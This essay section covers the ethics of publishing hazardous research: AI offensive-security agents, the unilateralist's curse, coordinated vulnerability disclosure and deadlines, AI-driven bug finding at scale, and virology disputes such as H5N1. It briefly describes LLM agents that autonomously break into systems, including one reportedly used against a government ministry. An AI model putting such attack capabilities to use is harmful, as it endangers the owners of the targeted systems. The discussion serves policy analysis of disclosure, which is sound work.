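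The survey by Kaffee and colleagues points to a different timing problem. Respondents thought about misuse mostly while planning a project or writing it up, and less after submitting the paper. By then the tool is finished and its dangers are easier to see, but the researchers have already committed to publishing.

### Explanations other than careers

In Happe's sample, 40% of the peer-reviewed papers (those from Scopus) released code or prompts, compared with 68% of the preprints. If researchers released code because reviewers demanded reproducible results, rather than for career rewards, the peer-reviewed papers should have released it more often. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and some of the preprints may have been on their way to a journal.

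The effect of funders' open-science rules is harder to test because neither review recorded who funded each project and on what terms. Open-access rules determine who can read a paper once it exists, so they can't explain why someone wrote it. A rule that requires grant holders to share data or code could explain some releases. Comparing papers funded with and without such a rule could test this.

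Many researchers sincerely believe that openness protects people. For nine of the 15 prototypes in Happe's first review, the researchers said that defenders needed to prepare, and two teams said that attackers were already using LLMs. These statements call for some caution, because researchers write them for reviewers and are unlikely to admit that they published to get a job. The statements can also seem inconsistent with the results. One team reported that its system fully succeeded in half of its test environments and at least partly in nearly all of them, then wrote in its ethics section that the system's limited capabilities limited the harm it could do.

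The belief in openness has a serious basis in computer security, where Lent and colleagues note that most experts reject secrecy as a defence because it is hard to maintain and creates false confidence. Researchers also have reason to distrust companies that ask for secrecy. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that AI developers have told some researchers to redact their findings. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed that researchers consider more restraint in publishing, but it also warned that companies could use fear of misuse as an excuse to protect their commercial position.

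The belief that releasing attack tools helps defenders may be wrong for AI. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) concludes that openness probably protects people less in AI than in computer security. But researchers could still sincerely act on this belief, and it fits the table above at least as well as ambition does, because someone who held it would naturally acknowledge the danger of an attack tool and release it.

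A company can attract publicity by releasing a powerful system or by announcing that it is too powerful to release. When OpenAI said in February 2019 that it was withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, critics called the decision a media strategy to create hype, according to *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019). Neither a release nor such an announcement requires a detailed methods paper, so publicity is a poor explanation for why researchers publish hazardous details.

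The evidence better supports another explanation, that researchers honestly misjudge the risk. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 77% of respondents called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institutions' help in preventing misuse. People who seldom think about a risk and have little expert help will sometimes misjudge it.

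Even a careful judgement of risk can go out of date. The developers of three of the 15 prototypes in the first review argued that their prototypes were too unsophisticated for real use. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out that this defence has become weaker because anyone can connect an old agent to a new model. Cochise, an agent that Happe and Cito had built and released, became 16 to 25 times more successful with a newer generation of models, so their estimate of its risk could have been right on the day of release and badly wrong a year later. Happe and colleagues also report that in July 2026 someone used an open-source agent of this kind to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance.

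There is more direct evidence that researchers publish hazardous methods out of a belief in openness or through honest error than because of career pressure. These explanations partly overlap, however, because a researcher with a deadline has less time to look for a reason not to publish and less desire to find one.

### The unilateralist's curse

Researchers could publish too many hazardous methods even if none of them cared about credit. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members each want only what is best for everyone and can each act alone. If they all follow their own judgement, the most optimistic member decides for the group, so someone acts more often than is best. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this unilateralist's curse to the winner's curse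 at an auction, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

Suppose that ten teams independently discover the same hazardous method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that it is safe to release. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one team releases it is therefore

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

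If each team judges correctly nine times out of ten, the chance that at least one mistakenly publishes the method is 41% with five teams and 88% with twenty. This assumes that the teams make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same faulty evidence, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance would fall back towards 10%.

In practice, AI teams disagree about whether to release their work. One group in Happe's first review decided that the downsides of releasing its agents outweighed the benefits, while another released its code because it considered transparency central to science. When two such teams have similar tools, the public can get one even if only one team releases its version.

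Competition for credit worsens the unilateralist's curse by attracting more teams to the same problem and giving each a private reason to publish. Suppose ten teams each estimate the net harm of releasing a method, with independent, normally distributed errors, and publish if the estimate is below zero. If the true net harm is 1.28 times the standard deviation of the errors, each team has a 10% chance of wrongly publishing. If each team also values the career reward at a quarter of a standard deviation, that chance rises to about 15%, and the chance that at least one team publishes rises from 65% to about 80%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a modest bias in each team can considerably raise the chance that someone in the field publishes.

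Competition also weakens the incentive to withhold for teams that judge the danger correctly. If one team withholds the method, the chance that the other nine do too is 0.9^9, or 39%. Otherwise, the method gets out anyway and the team has given up the credit. A careful team could reasonably conclude that its restraint is pointless and publish first. If the others expect this, they have even less reason to wait. Withholding would still delay publication, and defenders can use a few extra months, but the team gets no credit for the delay.

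Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone when others in their position would not act. A team could apply it by consulting others before release. Many AI researchers might accept a similar practice. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 59% of those surveyed agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, a check for possible misuse before a paper, code or data goes public.

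The principle has a drawback, because a group can also be wrong about the person who defies it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, points out that the idea's inventors conceded that history does not clearly support the principle. The objection is strongest where people can reverse a mistake. They usually can't take back a published method, so caution is more attractive for methods than for, say, an unpopular theory.

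### Should AI researchers stop publishing?

Some people think that judging papers one at a time is already too permissive. In May 2024, Tamsin Leake, co-founder of the AI safety group Orthogonal, posted *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Leake (2024) argued that almost any idea about AI could be an information hazard. In Leake's view, building a superintelligent system that does what people want is harder than building one that doesn't, and the people trying to build one of any kind are more numerous and better funded. Leake concluded that a new idea posted in public is more likely to help them, and that authors can rarely tell in advance which ideas are the exceptions.

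Leake accepted that safety research would be harder if nobody published, but thought it would still be possible. Leake's case for not publishing also applies to a careful team that expects a rival to publish anyway. In Leake's view, each withheld idea gains a little time, which safety work needs more than capabilities work does because more of it has to happen in sequence. Withholding ideas is then worthwhile even if others publish theirs. Leake suspected that even publicising how powerful AI is does more harm than good, because only one capable group has to respond by building such AI.

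If Leake is right about the balance of people and money, the argument covers much more than attack tools, including some work meant to make AI safer. But it assumes that a poorly funded minority can make progress without open criticism or newcomers, and safety researchers would lose both. The best-funded developers would lose less, since they can share results internally. Other forum members have defended a narrower position, which is to withhold only results that would sharply reduce the cost of powerful AI or give it dangerous new abilities such as long-range planning. That would keep most safety research public, but it brings back the need to judge each paper, and with it the unilateralist's curse.

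There is also a good case that people exaggerate the role of careers. Well-meaning researchers would release too much even without a career reward, and many authors publish without releasing code. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* found no significant difference between academics and industry researchers in how much they thought authors should share, although universities generally rely more on papers when they judge people. Tenure committees give almost no weight to forum posts, yet people on LessWrong were sharing ideas about AI so freely that Leake asked them to stop.

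These points count against the simple view that researchers trade public safety for career advancement. They count less against a slower process, in which universities and laboratories keep hiring people who publish a lot, and those people then teach students and review papers. Researchers in a field selected this way would come to believe sincerely in openness and would give honest reasons for releasing their work, so asking about their motives would not reveal the effect of the rewards. Testing for that effect would require changing the rewards at some institutions but not others, then comparing researchers' decisions about publication.

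## How do security researchers delay disclosure and still get credit?

For more than twenty years, security researchers have partly resolved this conflict through coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually reports it privately to whoever can fix it, waits for an agreed period, and then publishes the details under their own name. This gives users some protection during the wait, and the finder normally loses little credit.

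The practice grew out of a dispute over how to disclose software flaws. In the early 1990s, people who reported a flaw to the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) often heard nothing for months. Some turned to full disclosure, which means publishing the details of a flaw at once, without waiting for a fix. According to Stewart and Cross (2013), supporters of full disclosure argued that users could protect themselves only if they knew exactly what was wrong, and that publicity forced vendors to act on flaws they might otherwise dismiss as hypothetical. Supporters of coordinating with vendors answered that the same details help attackers. Happe and colleagues note that professional security testers tended to favour full disclosure, while vendors preferred coordination.

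CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports of security flaws to vendors. In 2000, it adopted a policy of normally publishing a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a fix. This compromise gave vendors time to work on a fix and let finders know when the flaw would normally become public, even if the vendor ignored their report.

### One flaw, from private report to conference paper

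In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a postdoctoral researcher at KU Leuven, found a flaw in WPA2, the standard that then encrypted traffic on most Wi-Fi networks. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a new key. An attacker within range could replay the third message, which made the phone install the same key again and restart a counter whose values should never repeat. The repeated values let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic. Vanhoef called this a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK.

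Vanhoef and his co-author, Frank Piessens, submitted their paper to CCS, a leading security conference, on 19 May, before telling any vendor. Around 14 July, Vanhoef wrote to the vendors whose products he had tested. Their replies convinced him that the problem extended well beyond those products, so he brought in CERT/CC, which sent a general notice to vendors on 28 August.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. KRACK received ten numbers because it covered several related weaknesses. An organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers can reserve one while the flaw is still secret and fill in the record later. The record has an optional credit field, which can distinguish the person who found the flaw from the person who reported it.

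The developers of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, did not want to hold back a finished fix, so Vanhoef let them release it quietly at the end of August. He later called this a bad decision because someone could have studied the change and worked out the flaw before it was disclosed, though nobody is known to have done so. On 16 October, CERT/CC and many vendors published their advisories (public notices about a flaw and its fix), and the paper went online. CERT/CC's advisory thanked Vanhoef, and he presented the paper at CCS on 1 November.

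The researcher's claim to the discovery became more secure at each step, although some risk remained until the end.

| Step | Who can now confirm the finder's claim | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conference submission | Reviewers, in confidence | They reject the paper, or a rival publishes |
| Private report | The vendor, if it keeps the message | The vendor ignores it |
| Acknowledgement | The vendor, in writing | Someone else reports the same flaw to another vendor |
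| CVE number | The organisation that issued it | The credit field stays empty |
| Deadline | Everyone who agreed to the date | The vendor asks for more time |
| Fix and advisory | The public | An early fix gives the flaw away, or the advisory omits the finder |
| Conference paper | Other researchers and hiring committees | Very little |

The public announcement came 94 days after the first letters to vendors. But CCS would not have published the paper before the autumn, so Vanhoef would have spent most of that time waiting for publication anyway.

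Coordination can also protect credit for researchers who find a flaw after someone else. In June 2017 Jann Horn of Google reported two related processor flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown. Other researchers found them independently over the following months. Researchers from several of the teams wrote the academic papers together while the flaws were still secret, and the papers went online on 3 January 2018 with an announcement that credited all the teams. If Horn had published in June, the others would have received much less credit.

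### Deadlines

Horn belonged to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. For more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team therefore gave vendors 90 days to release a fix. From 2021, it published the details 30 days after the fix if the vendor met the deadline, and on day 90 if not. A vendor that was nearly ready could get up to 14 more days.

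By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had filed 2,131 reports under its 90-day deadline. Vendors fixed 95.5% of them in time, counting fixes made during the grace period, and the team published the other 95 without a fix. Of the 1,927 reports since February 2015, when the team introduced the grace period, vendors fixed 1,629 (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

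Project Zero wrote the rule and reported these results itself, without a comparison group. It acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those that had no deadline. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from vendors delaying fixes for flaws that others reported.

With a deadline, a vendor can't postpone a researcher's publication indefinitely. Project Zero extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, which took 216 days.

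In July 2025 the team began a trial of announcing much earlier that a report existed. Within about a week of each report, the team would publish the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but nothing that would materially help someone find the flaw (Willis, 2025). This was meant to warn companies that build on another vendor's code. A phone maker may not know that a chip supplier has a fix waiting, and its customers stay exposed until it finds out.

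The trial also provided a way to record priority, although Willis did not present it as one. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page gives each report a reference number and a date. When the team later publishes the full report, anyone can match it to an entry that has been public for months. The page also makes favouritism harder to hide. On 3 November 2026 it listed six reports whose deadlines had passed without a fix, and five of them concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones.

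### Payment, thanks and conference rules

Many vendors pay people who report flaws privately. These payments, called bug bounties, usually go only to the first person to report a given flaw, and many vendors refuse to pay anyone who publishes before the flaw is fixed. Bounties therefore reward researchers for being first without requiring them to publish. This is useful to freelancers, who may not want an academic career, but a university committee is unlikely to count a bounty as a research achievement.

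Vendors also thank finders in public. Apple names them in the notes to its security updates, and Microsoft ranks its most valuable contributors each year. Outsiders can use these acknowledgements, together with CVE records, to check what someone has found. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic through CVE records, advisories and notes on changes to the Linux kernel. The public credit was patchy, and VulnCheck's researcher, Patrick Garrity, had to read advisories by hand to catch some of them.

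Academic researchers depend more on conference rules. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy told authors in its 2025 and 2026 calls for papers that giving vendors 45 to 90 days' notice of a flaw before publication met their ethical obligations, and that only exceptional cases justified longer. Authors had to describe in the submitted paper what they had done or planned to do about the flaw, but they did not have to tell vendors before submitting. A researcher can therefore submit a paper for credit first and notify the vendor afterwards, as Vanhoef did.

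In 2025, USENIX Security, another leading conference, began requiring authors to discuss ethics and expecting them to share their code and data unless they could justify withholding something. Under rules like these, an author who withholds an attack program for a stated safety reason has followed the procedure, so the omission is less likely to look careless or secretive. Reviewers can still reject a paper whose authors handled a flaw badly, so getting credit requires some restraint.

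### Do deadlines and delays protect users?

The case for deadlines depends on whether publicity makes vendors work faster. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested this in 2010 with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. They found that on any given day, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects responded faster than closed-source vendors.

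Arora and his colleagues shared their data, which covered 2001 to 2003, and the blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long the flaws remained unpatched. Contrary to their estimate, the plot showed public flaws lasting longer than those that only the vendor knew about. One likely reason is that people report the most serious flaws privately, and vendors fix those first whether or not they are public. Arora and his colleagues took severity into account, so their estimate is better evidence than the plot. But nobody chose at random which flaws to publish, so the estimate is reliable only if they measured the important differences between the two kinds of flaw.

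Their estimate also concerns publication itself, whereas a deadline works mostly as a threat of publication. If vendors dislike publicity enough to hurry once it comes, they should also hurry to avoid it. Project Zero's record is consistent with this reasoning but doesn't prove it.

The argument for delay depends on how attackers respond to disclosure. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws disclosed fully to the public with flaws disclosed through limited channels. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at 960 firms. They matched the alerts to a national database of flaws to see when attackers first used each flaw and how many firms they tried it on.

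Attacks spread faster after full disclosure. They reached more of the firms, and a firm not yet attacked was more likely to suffer its first attack on any given day. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. In a summary for the LSE's business blog, the authors suggest that defenders put protections in place faster once they had the details, and that attackers then moved on. They decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

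Counting attacks may understate the benefit of waiting, though. Alerts don't show whether an attack succeeded, and attacks are more likely to succeed in the first week, when nobody has a patch, than against a network that has installed one. But finders who publish at once may choose different flaws from those who wait, which could explain part of the gap. Another limitation is that the alerts, according to Bhattacharya's class summary of the paper, date from 2006 and 2007, when working out an attack from a patch took a skilled person much longer than it does now.

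These two studies support a short delay with a firm deadline, because immediate publication leads to earlier attacks and an open-ended delay removes much of the vendor's reason to hurry. Neither study shows whether the best delay is 30, 45 or 90 days.

### When there is nobody to tell, or nothing to fix

Sometimes nobody responds to a report of a flaw. The vendor may have closed, or the only maintainer of a free program may have stopped reading email. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can look for someone else to help, but that takes time. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) halves the time Anthropic waits for a reply before turning to an outside coordinator, from 30 days to 15.

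A vendor may also reply that it will not fix the flaw. Project Zero then publishes the details, reasoning that a problem needs no secrecy if the vendor does not regard it as a security flaw. The researcher gets credit early, but users remain unprotected unless the publicity changes the vendor's mind.

Flaws that nobody can fix quickly are harder to handle. An error in a chip may remain until the owner replaces the machine. Anthropic also gives the examples of critical infrastructure software that is hard to update and mistakes in a technical standard, which may affect every product that follows it. For flaws like these, Anthropic agrees on a separate timetable with the vendor. Project Zero likewise says it will keep making rare exceptions for hardware. A researcher who finds such a flaw can no longer be sure when the wait will end.

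A court can delay publication indefinitely. Flavio Garcia at the University of Birmingham and Roel Verdult and Barış Ege at Radboud University in the Netherlands found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip that stops thieves from starting a car without its key. They told the chip's maker nine months before they were due to present the work at USENIX Security in 2013, far more notice than the usual 90 days. Volkswagen, which used the chip, obtained an injunction from the High Court in London, and the paper did not appear until August 2015, two years later than planned and with one sentence removed.

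Governments have also unintentionally obstructed reporting. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries to control exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added software for breaking into computers to its list. Happe and colleagues recount how researchers, bounty companies and large vendors protested because the wording could have hindered people reporting flaws across borders. The United States declined to adopt the rule as written, and the participating countries narrowed it. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

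### More flaws than people can fix

All of these arrangements depend on someone having time to read the report, which became much less certain in 2026. By mid-November, the organisations that assign numbers to security flaws had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice the total for all of 2025. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, attributes the count to VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

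Anthropic has found possible software flaws faster than people can check them. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had been able to check only about 6,000.

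Fixing flaws is a second bottleneck, after checking them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, used VulnCheck's analysis to examine the ledger as of 2 November. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

The real figure was probably higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The ledger also seems out of date. VulnCheck had traced twice as many published CVEs to Anthropic as the ledger listed as fixed. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a newer count, spread across 680 projects, of 629 fixed out of 5,087, which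 is still only about one in eight.

Many reports also waste their recipients' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November he had assessed or begun assessing 34 of them. According to VulnCheck, 19 were not security flaws, six were of low severity and nine were still awaiting a decision. Stenberg had already ended curl's bug bounty in January 2026, after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. The money had been attracting people who had not found anything.

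A backlog also threatens the finder's credit, because somebody else may report or fix the flaw first. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,650. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that others reported or fixed the flaws while the reports waited. Some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own models reported twice, so the increase may overstate how often this happened. But Anthropic agrees that different finders now find the same flaws more often, and gives this as a reason to change its deadlines.

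Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines within days of each other. On 13 November, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days after a fix, along with the grace period, and said it would publish every flaw 90 days after the report, fixed or not. The wait will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, with exceptions mainly for flaws that attackers are already using or that are already public. Anthropic will cut its period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports made from 1 January 2027.

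Silvanovich argues that secrecy protects users less than it used to, because AI models help attackers find the same flaws independently and turn new patches into attacks almost at once. Withholding the details after a fix therefore achieves little. Project Zero is reducing the period in stages because the vendors it consulted worried that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws, or that some vendors would give up on a deadline they could not meet.

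Vendors have reason to worry about shorter deadlines. Project Zero's public list at the start of November included 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had fixed or otherwise closed. Half of those took 42 days or more, and only 19 took 30 days or less. If vendors had not sped up, a 30-day rule would have made two-thirds of these flaws public before a fix was ready, and counting the reports that remained open would raise that proportion. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure spread attacks most when finders were reporting many flaws at once, apparently because defenders were busy. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers usually find the flaw within a month or two anyway, but neither Project Zero nor Anthropic has published a figure for how often they do.

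### Why waiting is cheap for the finder

In Hill and Stein's study, structural biologists lost more citations the longer they published after a rival. Nobody seems to have measured this for security papers, but a 90-day wait probably reduces citations less than it would in biology, because a conference takes months to review a paper and the vendor can prepare its fix in the meantime.

Knowing when a delay will end matters as much as how long it lasts. A doctoral student who knows she can publish in 90 days can choose a conference and plan her thesis around that date. Garcia and his colleagues could not plan this way once the decision to publish was up to a court.

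The public trail of reports, CVE numbers and advisories then shows who found the flaw and when. Scooped biologists lost citations despite dated records in the Protein Data Bank, so a trail is not enough by itself. In security, a vendor or coordinator also hears from all the finders before the public hears from any of them, and can name them together on the same day, as happened with Spectre and Meltdown. This works only while the finders keep to the agreement, because anyone who breaks it can still take most of the attention.

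The credit also depends on eventually publishing the details. A researcher who waits 90 days gets an advisory, a CVE record and perhaps a conference paper, but one who decides a flaw is too dangerous ever to describe gets at most a private payment and a line of thanks.

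## How has virology handled dangerous papers?

Virologists have sometimes had to decide how to handle a dangerous paper without a vendor to warn or a patch to wait for. Their best-known dispute over such papers was about two studies of H5N1 bird flu submitted to journals in 2011.

That September, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told an influenza conference in Malta that his team had altered H5N1 so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him as calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, had reached a similar result. The US government funded both projects, according to *A bio-objects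 approach to biosecurity*. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

By January 2012, H5N1 had killed 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections, or 59%. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes how experts disagreed about that figure. The virologist Peter Palese thought it was too high because doctors were counting only severe cases, while Michael Osterholm and a colleague replied that blood surveys supported a rate of 30% to 80%. Even a small fraction of that death rate would be catastrophic in a virus that spread easily between people, which H5N1 did not.

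### Advice to remove the details

The journals' editors asked for an opinion from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government on biological research that people could misuse. The board had little guidance. In 2007 it had proposed a system for overseeing such research, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that it was still waiting for an official response when the papers arrived. There was also no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after submission, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

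In December 2011 the board advised against publishing either paper in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the vote was unanimous. The board said the journals could print the main findings, but the authors should remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. It could not enforce this advice, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the work, agreed with it, and both journals held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported.

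The board wanted selected researchers to receive the full papers, because public health laboratories could use the details to look for dangerous changes in wild viruses. This plan would have been an early form of managed access, which means releasing sensitive material only to applicants whose identity and purpose someone has checked.

Nobody managed to set up a system for sharing the details with only selected readers. Someone would have had to choose those readers, many of them in countries where H5N1 was circulating, and then stop them from passing the details on. US export controls were another obstacle, because they exempt research intended for open publication, and details held back for a few readers could lose that exemption. A World Health Organization (WHO) expert meeting in February 2012 preferred to delay both papers and then publish them in full. When the board met again at the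 end of March, its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) still described a secure way of sharing such information as a critical need. Researchers did use a channel of this kind in 2025, for a protein-design paper.

### The reversal

At the March meeting the board considered revised versions of both papers, questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

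The majority had decided that neither revised paper would help anyone cause harm in the near term. They also thought the findings could improve surveillance, and that other countries might stop cooperating on flu if the United States seemed to be hiding useful information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was immediately useful to an attacker. They doubted that knowing the mutations would help surveillance much, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing monitoring was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread.

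It is hard to say how much of the reversal came from new information. The authors had clarified their results, and the revised papers looked less alarming to most of the board. But in December the board had preferred to redact the papers and give only selected readers the full details. By March it was clear that no system existed for giving them that access, so members had to choose between sharing the details with everyone or with no one. Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, later complained to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that outcome, which NIH denied.

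The Dutch government then told Fouchier that sending his revised manuscript to an American journal counted as exporting sensitive technology, so he needed a licence under European Union rules on dual-use goods. Fouchier replied that the rules exempted basic research and at first said he would submit the paper without a licence. He eventually applied under protest and received the licence in late April. His employer challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether a paper like his needs a licence. The licence requirement gave the Dutch government a legal power to stop publication, which the American board never had.

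Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* on 2 May 2012 and Fouchier's in *Science* on 21 June. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* gives March as the original publication date, so the controversy delayed the papers by roughly two to three months.

### What the authors lost and gained

Fouchier and Kawaoka lost very little credit. Both papers appeared in the journals they had chosen, and each has more than a thousand citations. Kawaoka published seven weeks earlier, but Fouchier had already announced his result in Malta, so nobody could accuse him of copying. Each journal also held a place for its paper throughout the dispute, which the scooped structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study could not count on.

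The conference announcement also weakened the case for redaction. The board thought the most significant finding was that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain until then. The announcement made this finding public before any reviewer had assessed the risk. The dispute was about the details of the research, mainly the methods and the list of mutations.

The case shows that a short delay need not reduce researchers' credit much when the journals cooperate and the researchers have already announced their result. How much credit a redacted version would have earned is unknown, because both papers came out in full.

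Other flu researchers may have lost more. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how the pause, planned for 60 days, lasted a year. A collective moratorium has an advantage over individual restraint because signatories can't scoop each other. But Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished their papers. A junior scientist who had planned to follow up their work lost a year and had nothing to publish from it.

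### Botulinum toxin and horsepox

In October 2013 a team at the California Department of Public Health announced a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They had found the bacterium that produces it in a sample from a sick infant. Their tests suggested that existing antitoxins, which neutralise the poison, did not work well against the new type. After consulting several federal agencies, the team published two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but withheld the toxin's gene sequence, which researchers normally place in a public database. They planned to release the sequence once doctors had an effective treatment.

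By 2015 the sequence was public, and government scientists had reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin after all. They also concluded that the supposed new type was a hybrid of two known ones. The discoverers had received credit for the find before releasing the most sensitive detail. The drawback of withholding it was that few outsiders could check the claim, and once they could, the discovery turned out to be less new and less threatening than it had seemed. If the discoverers had published everything at once, they might have had to revise their claim sooner.

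The arrangement worked much like coordinated disclosure in software. The authors were waiting for a treatment and could reasonably expect one to become available.

In the second case, David Evans and Ryan Noyce at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, a virus that scientists believed was extinct, from made-to-order pieces of DNA. Horsepox isn't known to be dangerous to people, but the same general approach might work for smallpox, a close relative that killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eliminated it. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for the work.

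Evans told a WHO committee about the result in November 2016, and Tonix announced it the following March. *Science* and *Nature Communications* declined the paper. An editor at *Science* said it did not offer enough new biology to justify the work of handling its security risks. *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that judges whether research is sound but not how important it is, published the paper in January 2018. A committee at the journal had first considered the potential for misuse and decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

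Critics disagreed with that decision. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity researcher at George Mason University, argued that the world already had smallpox vaccines and that the case for a new one based on horsepox was weak. The authors answered that other scientists had assembled poliovirus from scratch in 2002, so informed readers already knew that something like this was possible. Both arguments have some force, but the authors' argument justifies publishing the finding better than it justifies publishing the method. Poxviruses are far larger than poliovirus, which makes them harder to assemble, and a paper that explains how to overcome that difficulty tells readers more than that it can be done.

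The refusals denied Evans and his colleagues some prestige but did not keep the method private. This is the unilateralist's curse, with journals rather than research teams making the decision. An author can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, so the least worried editor eventually decides whether it is published. The first editors to refuse it may not know which journal will consider it next.

### What the American rules cover

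After the H5N1 dispute, US officials moved most of their attention from finished papers to grant applications. In March 2012, while the board was still meeting, the government released a policy under which its agencies would review seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed viruses, bacteria and toxins. Epstein notes that this policy would have covered both H5N1 projects when they first applied for funding. It would not have covered the horsepox work, which was privately funded and used a virus that was not on the list.

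Rules for funding H5N1 research followed in 2013. One condition was that researchers expected to share their results broadly to benefit public health, so a project whose results would have to stay secret was a poor candidate for funding. By 2017 officials had changed "broadly shared" to "responsibly communicated" because they recognised that sharing some results widely could increase the danger.

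Much of the later argument has been about "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. The term covers a good deal of harmless biology, and Epstein traces a 2021 shouting match in the Senate to its ambiguity. Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, where the COVID-19 pandemic began. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, insisted that it had not. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only work that met the government's threshold for special review.

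| Rule | What it covered | When review took place | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents | Before funding and during the work | Agencies could demand safeguards or refuse money |
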